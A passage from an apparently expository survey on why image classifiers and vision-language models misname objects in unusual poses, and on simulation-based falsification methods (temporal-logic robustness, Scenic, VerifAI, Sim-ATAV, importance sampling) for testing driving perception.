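People with enough time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, so these images clearly showed enough to choose the right label, which was in doubt for the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, scored 70.1%, about what a viewer would get by knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest. The artificial look of the renders can't explain the networks' errors, because all five networks were right on 91% to 100% of images with objects turned by only 10°.

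The Gemini models are the exception. On the 96 rotated images, Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one image of the human average. Ollikka and colleagues can't explain why. Gemini's training data may have included the 3D models, which were available online, or more rotated objects than other models' training data, but Google has published too little about the training to check. Rewording the question also changes the scores by a few points. On the images that had fooled EfficientNet, a different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

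Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, which may be partly because the researchers counted any reply outside the two options as an error. Having two options also makes the test easier than most real uses, where the model isn't given a short list of answers. In the AdvDreamer study, which asked open questions about photographs with a repositioned object, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 50%.

#### Does the choice of images favour people?

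Almost half of the rotated images were in the test because EfficientNet had misclassified them. Networks tend to fail on the same images, so this selection could have biased the test against them. To check, the researchers scored these images separately from the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly. The five pure-vision networks averaged 54.2% on the images EfficientNet got wrong and 80.0% on those it got right, where the best of the five reached only 82%. People were nearly perfect on both sets, with no significant difference between them.

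That check may be slightly biased the other way, since a pose that one network solved is probably easier than average for the others. A random sample would include solved and failed poses in their natural proportions. If EfficientNet fails on 15% to 25% of random rotations, as Abbas and Deny's results suggest, the five networks would average about 75% on such a sample. The selection therefore lowered their score by roughly eight points, while the gap between them and people is over 30 points.

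#### Are hurried people like networks?

At 40 milliseconds, people scored about the same as the pure-vision networks. To see whether they also failed on the same images, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency. Two viewers who are right with probabilities p and q, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the images. If the share on which they actually match is c_obs, the error consistency is

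κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Two viewers who are each right on 70% of images would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them. That level of agreement gives a κ of 0, and agreement on 79% gives a κ of 0.5.

Networks were significantly more consistent with each other than with the hurried people, though the images were chosen by one network's errors, which probably exaggerates the similarity between networks a little. People and networks also seem to make different kinds of mistakes. The networks labelled the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw from its overall shape that it couldn't be one. Hurried people had trouble with a jellyfish, which has the outline of a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, possibly from the pattern on its surface. The researchers conclude that people rely more on overall structure and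 networks more on details. That is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, and they acknowledge that a proper test would need to vary texture and shape separately.

### Why unusual poses are hard

#### Missing poses in the training data

*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a study of vision for the iCub robot, notes that the mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables, and that networks failed when these objects were tilted away from the vertical. *RotationNet* (2016) tested how training poses affect accuracy, using 3D models from 55 categories. A network trained on objects that all faced the same way correctly classified 90% of test objects in that orientation and 38% of randomly turned ones. Training on randomly turned objects raised accuracy on randomly turned test objects to 73%.

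Networks with huge training sets do better, which also fits this account, since a collection of 300 million pictures will contain some overturned chairs. This evidence is indirect, because more data also improves a network in other ways. Part of EfficientNet-L2's advantage probably comes from its training method, which included rotating the flat pictures. Abbas and Deny show that it became very robust to rotated pictures but still lost accuracy when the object itself was rotated.

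Poses missing from the training data can't be the whole explanation. *RotationNet*'s accuracy recovered to 73%, not 90%, and Madan and colleagues found that even networks trained evenly on all views made errors after tiny camera movements. Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet's own photographs. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category and to 50% with 64, a much smaller gain than such retraining usually brings on other datasets. But the last layer only combines features computed by the rest of the network, so retraining it couldn't help much if those features were learned from upright objects.

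All 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested did worst when the object was turned by about 90°, and better when it was turned further. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because it should make an upside-down truck at least as hard to recognise as one standing on its nose. At 90°, a long object may point straight at the camera, which hides most of its shape. The same was true of many of the images that people failed to recognise when they saw them for 40 milliseconds. So part of the difficulty is in the image itself, and it affects people too when they have little time to look.

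#### No knowledge of three-dimensional shape

A network that learned the three-dimensional form of a chair could in principle recognise it from any side, even one it had never seen. Training on single photographs does not directly require a network to learn this form, because surface patterns and familiar outlines are usually enough to identify the object.

The best evidence that training on several views changes this is *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026). It compared more than 300 people with two kinds of network on an odd-one-out task, in which the viewer picks the image that shows a different object. VGGT, a network that learns by relating several views of a scene, matched human accuracy without any training on the task. DINOv2-Large, which learned from single images, scored 28.5% on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. VGGT starts from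 DINOv2's image features, so the improvement must come from what VGGT learned on top of them.

A viewer can match an abstract shape across several pictures without having a name for it, but naming an overturned bus in a single picture requires linking its shape to the word "bus". The study makes it more likely that ordinary image networks fail to capture something about shape, but it doesn't show that multi-view training would raise their scores on Ollikka and colleagues' images.

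#### No extra time to think

A pure-vision network does the same amount of calculation for every image, but people take longer over difficult ones. Abbas and Deny cite older psychology experiments in which the time needed to name a familiar object grew in proportion to how far it was from upright. They hypothesize that the brain uses recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones so that the image passes through the system more than once.

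The timing results of Ollikka and colleagues fit this hypothesis. Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by about 8 points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones, so the extra time matters most for unusual poses. Earlier work they cite suggests that signals in the visual system travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds. A mask after 40 milliseconds would therefore interrupt processing before feedback starts, while a mask after 150 would leave time for some feedback. Eye movements start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though they may contribute to the last ten points.

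Other explanations of the timing are possible. Signals from the eye are noisy, and a longer look may simply give the brain more evidence. Feedback could also be how the brain collects that extra evidence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Gemini's result counts against the idea that extra time is necessary. Gemini was told to answer in one or two words, so it had little room to reason in writing first, yet it scored about as well as people who had looked for two seconds. Unless Gemini had already seen the objects, this suggests that a large enough network with suitable training may be able to do in one pass what the brain does in several. Neither study included the more direct test of giving one model varying amounts of time to reason about the same rotated objects.

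Of the three explanations, a lack of unusual poses in the training data has the strongest support, because changing the training poses in a controlled experiment changed the results. The other two have some support, but nobody has shown that adding shape knowledge or processing time makes a classifier better at naming rotated objects.

### Recognising a rotated object and reasoning about the rotation

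Two studies from 2026 test what VLMs understand about rotation, which is a separate ability from recognising rotated objects. A person can recognise an upside-down chair at once without knowing how many degrees it has turned, or judge that an unfamiliar machine part has made a quarter turn without knowing what the part is called.

OR-Bench, the benchmark in Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5°. In most of its tasks the model sees two photographs of one product and has to compare them. If the turntable stood at angles a₁ and a₂, the rotation between them is

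θ = min(|a₁ − a₂|, 360° − |a₁ − a₂|).

Views at 350° and 30° are therefore 40° apart, not 320°. The products turn only about their vertical axis, so none is ever on its side or upside down.

Twelve VLMs correctly identified whether the product had turned in 87.8% of cases on average, and several were right almost every time. They were much worse at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, with 40.5% accuracy compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, did best with 53.1%.

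When asked for an exact angle, the three models studied most closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time. Without the photographs, at least 97.5% of their answers were still one of these three angles, which suggests a tendency learned from text. The photographs changed 37% of the answers, but they helped almost only when the product hadn't turned. People also found exact angles difficult, with 56.5% correct, but their mistakes were usually close, such as 45° for 30°.

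The models had more information than they used. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict the size of the turn from each model's internal activations just before it answered. When the task was to say whether the turn was small, medium or large, this classifier was clearly more accurate than the model's own answers. Giving similar information back to three of the models as text raised their average score over all eight tasks by 8 to 13 points. So at least part of the weakness lies in how the models turn visual information into an answer, which a test that only counts wrong answers would not show.

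In the other study, *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine small open VLMs an image and asked what it would look like after a 180° turn in the image plane. Some of the images were short strings of characters that still make sense upside down, as the digits 68 become 89. Seven of the nine models could read both the original and the turned string about 90% of the time or more. When the models saw only the original, the best one predicted the turned string correctly 6.1% of the time.

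High accuracy at reading the turned strings is little evidence of robustness to unusual poses, because a turned 68 looks like an ordinary 89. Poor vision doesn't fully explain the low score on prediction, since models that received the characters as text had similar trouble. Both results matter for a robot that has to plan how to turn an object, but neither shows how often a VLM would fail to recognise a van on its roof.

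A limited search found no published test of how well the frontier models of 2026 name objects in unusual poses. The results for Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and later models have replaced all three. Newer models may well do better, since the Gemini models already came close to human performance. The 147 images and the code are public, so testing newer models would be simple, although the images may now be in their training data.

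## Falsification tools for driving perception

A car's vision model can mislabel an image without causing any harm. A detector that misses a parked van in one frame and finds it in the next costs the car a fraction of a second of warning, but one that misses the van until the car is ten metres away will probably cause a crash. Counting misclassified images doesn't distinguish these cases, so engineers who use falsification tools test the whole car and look for perception errors that make it break a requirement. They run the detector, planner and brakes in a closed loop with a simulator, so that braking changes what the camera records a moment later.

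Testing the whole car also avoids some of the trouble with labels. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a formal specification for a perception component as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A rule for the whole car, such as "stay at least two metres from every pedestrian", is much easier to check because the simulator records where every pedestrian is.

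### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. It combines ordinary conditions, such as "the distance is more than 2 m", with "not", "and", "or" and a few operators for time, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time:

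always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100).

A program can check this on a recorded run and answer yes or no. It can also calculate a satisfaction value, ρ, which is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it doesn't. The rules are:

- for a condition such as d > 2, ρ is the margin, d − 2
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger
- "always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest

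For the aircraft, these rules give the smallest value over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100). If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the value at that moment is max(−50, 200) = 200, so they are safe. Most papers call ρ "robustness", but it describes a single run, not the classifier's robustness.

In an invented example, a car approaches an obstacle and must always stay more than 2 m away. The tester varies only the fog density and records the distance once a second.

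| Fog density | Distance in metres at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | Result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30, 18, 9, 6, 5 | Pass | 3.0 |
| 20% | 30, 17, 7, 3.5, 2.8 | Pass | 0.8 |
| 30% | 30, 17, 6, 2.4, 1.4 | Fail | −0.6 |

After two runs, a tester who records only passes and failures has two passes and no reason to prefer thicker fog to thinner. The ρ values show that the margin fell by 2.2 m when the fog increased by 10 points. If the trend continues, 30% fog will produce a failure, so that is the setting to try next. In general, with φ for the scene parameters, s(φ) for the run they produce and ψ for the specification, the search tries to solve

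minimise ρ(ψ, s(φ)) over φ in Φ,

and stops when ρ falls below zero.

This works only if ρ changes before the car fails. If a detector finds the obstacle equally early in all fog up to 29% and then misses it completely, ρ stays at 3.0 until it suddenly drops, and the search has nothing to follow. The choice of units can also change what the search focuses on. Suppose the car must keep its distance and stay under a speed limit, and it is within those limits by 0.5 m and 3 km/h. "And" takes the smaller number, 0.5, so the search tries to reduce the distance margin. If the tester measures distance in centimetres, the numbers become 50 and 3, and the search tries to reduce the speed margin instead. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, such as rescaling the quantities, which requires knowing their ranges in advance. Another is to calculate a separate ρ for each quantity and let the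 search choose which to reduce next.

### Describing a range of scenes in Scenic

The tester also has to define Φ, the scenes that the search may use. Listing a minimum and maximum for every parameter is awkward for traffic, because most combinations put cars inside each other or off the road. Scenic is a programming language made for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a distribution over scenes, and each time it runs it produces one of them. The following program, in the syntax of the 2019 version, places a badly parked van in front of the car under test:

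```
ego = Car on rightLane.median
spot = OrientedPoint on rightLane.median
van = Car at spot offset by (-1, 1) @ 0,
    facing (-40, 40) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to van) > 15
```

The first line puts the car under test, which Scenic calls `ego`, at a random point on the centre line of the right-hand lane. The second picks another random point on that line, and this point also has a direction. The van stands up to a metre to either side of this point, at an angle of up to 40° to the direction of the road. A pair such as `(-1, 1)` means a value drawn uniformly from that interval. The last line rules out scenes in which the van is within 15 m of the car. The names `Car`, `rightLane` and `roadDirection` come from a separate file that describes the simulator's world.

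The program therefore sets the limits of the search and the probability of each scene within them. These uniform intervals are guesses made for convenience, so the failure rate they produce, like the one from uniformly sampled poses, doesn't predict the rate on real streets.

The 2019 version describes only how a scene starts. Later versions can also give each road user a behaviour, which is a rule for choosing its next action from the current state of the simulation. For example, a pedestrian can step out when the car comes within a certain distance instead of at a fixed time.

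### VerifAI's search loop

VerifAI is a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches such a space of scenes. It repeats four steps:

1. A sampler picks the scene parameters, either from a Scenic program or from a list of ranges.
2. A simulator runs the scene with the car's own software in control.
3. A monitor calculates ρ for the finished run.
4. The toolkit stores any failure in a table, and some samplers use ρ to adjust where they look next.

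The simplest sampler draws scenes at random. Another uses a Halton sequence, the evenly spread list of points that Jain and colleagues used for rotations. To get the value of a parameter in the i-th sample, the sampler writes i in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the radix point. In base 2, the first four values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 of the way through the range. A second parameter uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. The points leave fewer large gaps than random ones, but the sampler doesn't use earlier results, so it keeps running simulations in regions where the car is never in danger.

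The cross-entropy sampler does use the results. It divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and gives every bucket the same starting probability. When scenes from a bucket lead to failures, it raises that bucket's probability. Because it treats each parameter separately, it can miss combinations that cause failures. If the detector fails on white vans in fog and on dark vans at night, the failures may be spread evenly over both van colours, so the sampler won't favour either colour. CMA-ES, the search method that Madan and colleagues used for camera positions, can detect some of these combinations because it also learns how parameters vary together.

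Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the ρ values found so far. For any untried scene, the model predicts ρ and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The sampler then picks a scene where ρ might be very low, because the prediction is either low or uncertain. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

Dreossi and colleagues tested the toolkit on a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when it was within 15 m. The specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to swing out too far. The search could make small changes to the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car. It found a scene in which the broken-down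 vehicle was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of it. The car started to change lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

This finding is useful to an engineer because it identifies a cause that more training images might fix. Dreossi and colleagues say that samplers guided by ρ found such scenes efficiently, but they don't report how many simulations the search needed or how a random sampler did on the same task. The case therefore shows that the method works, but not how much the guidance helped.

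They also simulated variations on a real accident from March 2017 in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car going straight through an intersection. Two lanes of stopped traffic had blocked the view. The researchers varied the starting positions and gave the self-driving car a warning from an imaginary "smart intersection" to find how early the warning had to come for the car to avoid the crash reliably. They used no vision model, because neither driver could have seen the other in time.

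Some of VerifAI's developers have also used it to choose tests for a real car on a track and to repair an aircraft taxiing system.

### Running more simulations and checking more requirements

A detailed driving simulation can take a minute or more, which limits how many scenes a tester can try. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) extended the toolkit to run several copies of the simulator at once. They tested it on seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for 30 minutes each. The car's centre had to stay at least 5 m from the centres of other vehicles. Five parallel processes completed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many simulations as one process, and 3.9 times as many on average.

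The speed-up can exceed five because some runs end early, so the number of simulations completed depends partly on which scenes the sampler draws. Certainty improves less than speed, because the width of a confidence interval for the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Five times as many simulations should make the interval about 45% as wide. Viswanadha and colleagues measured widths of 44% to 61% of the original.

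In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) got a smaller speed-up with the same tools, 3.09 times with five processes, partly because one process still chooses all the scenes. They tested a network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, a step that usually comes after perception. The predictions were best in two scenarios where other vehicles mostly drove straight or changed lanes once, and about 3% of the sampled scenes there produced failures. In two scenarios where an oncoming vehicle turned left across an intersection, 36% and 51% of the sampled scenes produced failures.

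#### Balancing known failures against untried scenes

A sampler that keeps returning to a bucket with many failures will find the same failure over and over. Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing how often each pays out. For each bucket j, it calculates

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j),

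where μ_j is the share of failures among the samples from that bucket, T_j is the number of those samples, and t is the number of samples overall. The sampler uses the bucket with the highest Q.

Suppose after 100 samples, one bucket has produced failures in 20% of 40 tries and another has produced none in 5 tries. The first has Q = 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the second has Q = 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second bucket next. In the CARLA tests, this method found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied. It found more failures than the Halton sampler.

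#### Several requirements at once

A car has to avoid collisions, obey traffic laws and keep a safe distance, but some of these requirements matter more than others. Viswanadha and colleagues let the tester rank them in a diagram called a rulebook, without having to rank every pair. The search keeps a list of failures. A new failure replaces an earlier one if it is worse on at least one requirement and if every requirement on which it is better ranks below one on which it is worse. If the rulebook doesn't determine which failure is worse, the search keeps both.

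The researchers tested this at a four-way intersection with five other vehicles, where staying 5 m from each vehicle was a separate requirement. With a priority order, the parallel search found a scene that broke all five requirements at once, and the serial search found one that broke four. Without an order, the parallel search reached four and the serial search three. When the researchers merged the five requirements into one, so that only breaking all of them counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler found no failure.

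The merged version is hard because of how ρ is calculated. The requirements for each vehicle are joined by "or", so the car passes if it stays clear of at least one vehicle. "Or" takes the largest value, so the combined ρ depends only on the vehicle with the largest margin. A scene in which the car hits four vehicles and misses the fifth by 20 m has the same ρ as one in which it misses all five by 20 m. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the rulebook, because it changed the sampler as well as the way of combining requirements.

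### Testing the controller and the classifier separately

Every search so far runs the full simulation for every scene. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the work by first finding out where a perception error could matter at all. They use these steps:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting conditions from which the car stays safe.
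2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. The researchers call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. Test the real classifier on its own, using only images that belong to this region.
5. Run the full simulation for the images that it gets wrong.

Outside the region of uncertainty, the classifier isn't worth testing. If the car crashes even with perfect vision, the cause is something else, perhaps faulty brakes or an obstacle that was too close. If it stops safely even with a classifier that is always wrong, another sensor has detected the obstacle.

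The researchers tried this on a simulated emergency-braking system approaching a stationary car. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the starting distance from 0 to 60 m. Radar measured distances up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relied on a camera and an image classifier. The first two steps used imaginary classifiers that don't look at images, so the search varied only the starting speed and distance.

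There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels, so the researchers varied only three properties of a desert-road scene: how far to the side the other car stood, how far away it was, and how bright the picture was. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3 on 1,000 evenly spread combinations. AlexNet often missed the car when it stood in the middle of the road and did better when it stood in one of the two lanes, probably because its training photographs contained few cars in the middle.

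For selected cases, they then ran the whole system with AlexNet and calculated ρ for the requirement that the distance must stay above zero.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the other car | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road, dark picture | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road, dark picture | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Far right, dark picture | 9.09 |
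| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road, dark picture | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Far left, dark picture | 12.41 |

A distance of minus 24 m presumably means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle. With the same speed and distance, moving the other car to the side so that AlexNet recognised it turned two of the crashes into safe stops. This is good evidence that the misclassification caused those crashes, which a list of failed runs alone wouldn't provide.

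The car stopped safely despite some misclassifications, from 28 mph at 50 m, 24 mph at 35 m and 25 mph at 45 m, with margins of 7 to 10 m. These cases lie within the region of uncertainty, where a classifier that is always wrong leads to a crash. The car may have stopped because the real classifier was wrong for only part of the approach. The region therefore narrows the search, but the final simulation is still necessary.

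Inception-v3 was more accurate than AlexNet overall, but the sampling found an isolated error in a region where all its other answers were right. The car in that picture was 4.88 m away. At that distance the system uses radar and ignores the classifier, so the error didn't affect any run, though it would have counted as a success in a search for misclassified images.

The method requires a classifier that is separate from the rest of the system. A car whose neural network maps camera images directly to steering has no such classifier to replace with an imaginary one. "Always wrong" would also be harder to define for a system with several cameras and learned sensor fusion than for a classifier that answers yes or no. The researchers also had to specify by hand how a distance in metres corresponds to a position in the image.

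The researchers ran another experiment without the imaginary classifiers, in which a simulated car had to brake for cows. Their detector reached 95% accuracy on ordinary validation images. Moving the cow by up to 4 m, turning it and changing the amount of red in the picture revealed a cluster of errors and one isolated error. Most of the misclassified images the researchers tried in simulation led to a collision.

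### Covering arrays and simulated annealing

Some scene parameters, such as whether a vehicle is a hatchback or a lorry, have no natural order, so a search can't adjust them gradually as it can fog density. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) handle these parameters separately in Sim-ATAV, a tool described in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*.

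For these parameters, they use a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every combination of any two settings. With three yes-or-no parameters, such as fog, a white van and dark clothing, there are eight possible scenes. Four are enough to cover every pair:

| Fog | White van | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the list would catch a detector that fails on white vans in fog. It could miss one that fails only when all three conditions hold.

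The number of tests that a covering array saves grows quickly with the number of parameters. Tuncali and colleagues simulated a street with parked cars and a pedestrian who walks out between them and then turns back. They varied the models and colours of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, the presence of fog, two starting positions and the walking speed. Even with only four values for each position and speed, there are 31 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs of parameter values.

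Sim-ATAV then takes the most promising tests from the array, keeps their colours, car models and fog, and searches over the positions and speed by simulated annealing. This method makes a small random change and keeps it if the result improves. If the result gets worse by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. A change that worsens the result by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being kept at T = 1 and under 1% at T = 0.1. The search can therefore leave a poor region early on but rarely accepts worse results later.

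The researchers looked for "glancing" cases, where the car barely hits or barely misses something, rather than the worst crash. They did this by minimising the absolute value of ρ. Crashes were easy to find because the controller was simple, and a high-speed crash may be one that no controller could have avoided. They ran each method for 20 trials of 200 simulations each.

Random testing alone was furthest from zero on average. Using the covering array for 47 of the simulations and random positions and speeds for the other 153 came closer, and using annealing for those 153 came closest. This ranking supports combining the covering array with annealing to find borderline cases. It is weak evidence of which method is best at finding failures, since all three could find them easily, and annealing had the advantage of directly minimising the number the researchers used to compare the methods.

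#### What a requirement leaves in and out

An extended study, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), applies Sim-ATAV to five requirements. One forbids any collision. Two concern perception alone and limit how long the car may fail to detect a visible object or misjudge its position. Another forbids a collision soon after such a fault, and the last forbids unnecessary or repeated hard braking.

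A rule against all collisions can be too strict. A search that controls the other vehicles will drive one into the car under test, which shows nothing about the car's software. Counting only collisions linked to a perception fault excludes many of these cases. In a test with another driver running a red light, the search took 58 simulations to find a run in which the car misjudged the other vehicle's position, braked too late and crashed.

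The study also tested a pedestrian stepping out in front of a parked car, using the camera alone. It ran a covering array of 195 tests, then used up to 300 annealing simulations for each requirement to look for failures near the tests that had passed.

| Requirement | Failures in the 195 array tests | Further failures from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| No long failure to detect a visible object | 65 | 8 |
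| No collision soon after a perception fault | 67 | 12 |

Most of the failures came from the covering array, which doesn't use ρ. A third of its tests ended in a collision, so random tests would probably have found many failures too, though the study doesn't include that comparison. Finding failures by annealing was harder because it started from tests that the car had passed.

A run can break the third requirement only if it contains a collision, so the equal counts of 67 mean that every collision in the array tests followed soon after a perception fault. The fault didn't necessarily cause the collision, however. The car's speed ranged up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), and it started from a position that left it 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front. At top speed, the car covers 42 m in that time, but it needs about 46 m to stop even when braking at 1 g. Some of these collisions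 may therefore have been unavoidable even with perfect vision. Repeating each run with a perfect detector, as in the first step of compositional falsification, would show which ones.

### Generating different kinds of scenario

A Scenic program or a covering array varies the details of a situation that somebody has already thought of. Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, generate the situations too. Their framework, VIVAS, uses a simplified model of motorway traffic and a model checker, a program that tries to prove that something can't happen in a model. The researchers give the model checker a claim, such as that one car can't overtake and then cut in while another brakes. If the claim is false, the model checker produces a sequence of events that disproves it. VIVAS then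 fills in exact positions and speeds and runs the sequence as a test in CARLA.

The framework also checks whether the simulated run matches the intended sequence. If the car under test brakes early, the planned overtaking may never happen, so passing the test would not show how the car handles overtaking. VIVAS counts only matching runs towards its coverage. Full coverage means only that the tests include every kind of situation in the simplified model, so a model without pedestrians produces no tests with pedestrians.

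Before the main tests, Goyal and colleagues tried three driving systems that had ranked in the top five of a public CARLA competition. Within a few runs, they noticed that one stopped completely whenever another vehicle drew level in the next lane. Another changed lanes erratically at the start of a scenario. The researchers set both aside and tested the third. All three were limited to 5 m/s (18 km/h), which is very slow for a motorway. Systems that rank highly in a competition can evidently still have serious faults that are easy to find with different scenarios.

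*ANTI-CARLA* (2022) presents another framework for testing different driving systems in the same simulator. It says such tools were unavailable for open-source simulators, but Viswanadha and colleagues had already connected VerifAI to CARLA.

### From finding a failure to estimating its probability

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the car is safe. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* notes that, for systems of this general kind, no algorithm can always decide whether some run breaks the specification. Random testing can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 200 independent random runs all pass, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A guided search gives no such limit, because its runs aren't drawn at random from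 the conditions on the road.

A failure that the search does find may be extremely rare. The share of failures among a guided sampler's runs can't show how rare, because the sampler deliberately returns to bad regions. Corso and colleagues therefore separate falsification from two other tasks, both of which need a probability model. If x is everything that varies in a run, such as the weather, sensor noise and a pedestrian's steps, and p(x) is its probability density, the tasks are to find

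the most likely failure: the x with the highest p(x) among runs that break ψ,

and to estimate

the failure probability: P_fail = the probability that a run breaks ψ when x is drawn from p.

P_fail is the average-case failure rate again, applied to whole runs instead of single images.

#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the actions are disturbances to the car's surroundings. At each time step the program might choose how a pedestrian moves and how large the sensor error is. The reward has two parts:

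- at every step, log p(x_t | s_t), the log-probability of the chosen disturbance given the current state
- at the end of a run without a failure, a large penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed the obstacle

The penalty steers the program towards collisions, much as ρ guides a falsifier. The log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the program searches for the most likely collision.

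Suppose the sensor errors follow a bell curve, and the car crashes after either one error of five standard deviations or four errors of one standard deviation each. The density of an error of z standard deviations is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The single large error contributes exp(−12.5) and the four small ones together contribute exp(−2), so the four small errors are about 36,000 times as likely. An ordinary falsifier might return either, but an engineer would much rather know about the four small errors, since they could happen on any journey.

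Finding the most likely failure still doesn't measure the failure rate, because a car might have one fairly likely way to crash and thousands of less likely ways that together cause more crashes.

#### Importance sampling

Random runs can estimate P_fail directly, but they are wasteful when failures are rare. Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, q, that makes failures more common, then corrects for having done so:

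P_fail ≈ (1/n) Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose 0.1% of journeys have dense fog, and the car crashes on 20% of foggy journeys and never otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, so a thousand ordinary random runs would most likely contain no crash. If the tester makes half the runs foggy, about 500 will have fog and about 100 will crash. Fog is now 500 times too common, so each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 crashes.

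Falsification can help choose q, because the failures it finds show which conditions q should sample more often. But q may neglect a kind of failure that nobody has found. If the car also crashes when low sun shines into the camera, and q almost never includes low sun, the estimate will usually miss those crashes and still look precise.

The estimate also depends on p. Weather records can supply the frequency of fog or rain, but it is much harder to estimate how often a van stands askew in front of an orange lorry. If p assumes dense fog on 0.1% of journeys and the real figure is 1%, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and more simulations won't correct the error.

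## Searching whole episodes of driving and robot control

When a car or a robot arm acts on what it sees, one mistake can change everything it sees for the rest of the run, or episode. Write s_t for the state of the simulated world at step t, π for the policy (the program that chooses actions) and g for the simulator's model of motion. An episode repeats

I_t = R(s_t, φ), a_t = π(I_t), s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t),

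and the search looks for scene parameters φ that maximise a loss summed over the whole episode, J(φ) = Σ_t C_t.

An early error may grow or disappear, depending on how the policy responds to it. Suppose a car drifts 2 cm sideways at every step, and a share k of its existing offset e survives each step:

e_{t+1} = k e_t + 2 cm.

With k = 0.5 the car corrects itself and never strays more than 4 cm, but with k = 1.1 it is 1.15 m off course after 20 steps. A policy trained only on views from the middle of the lane could well have a k above 1, because each step takes it further from the views it trained on. An open-loop test can't measure k, because the car follows a recorded path whatever the policy outputs.

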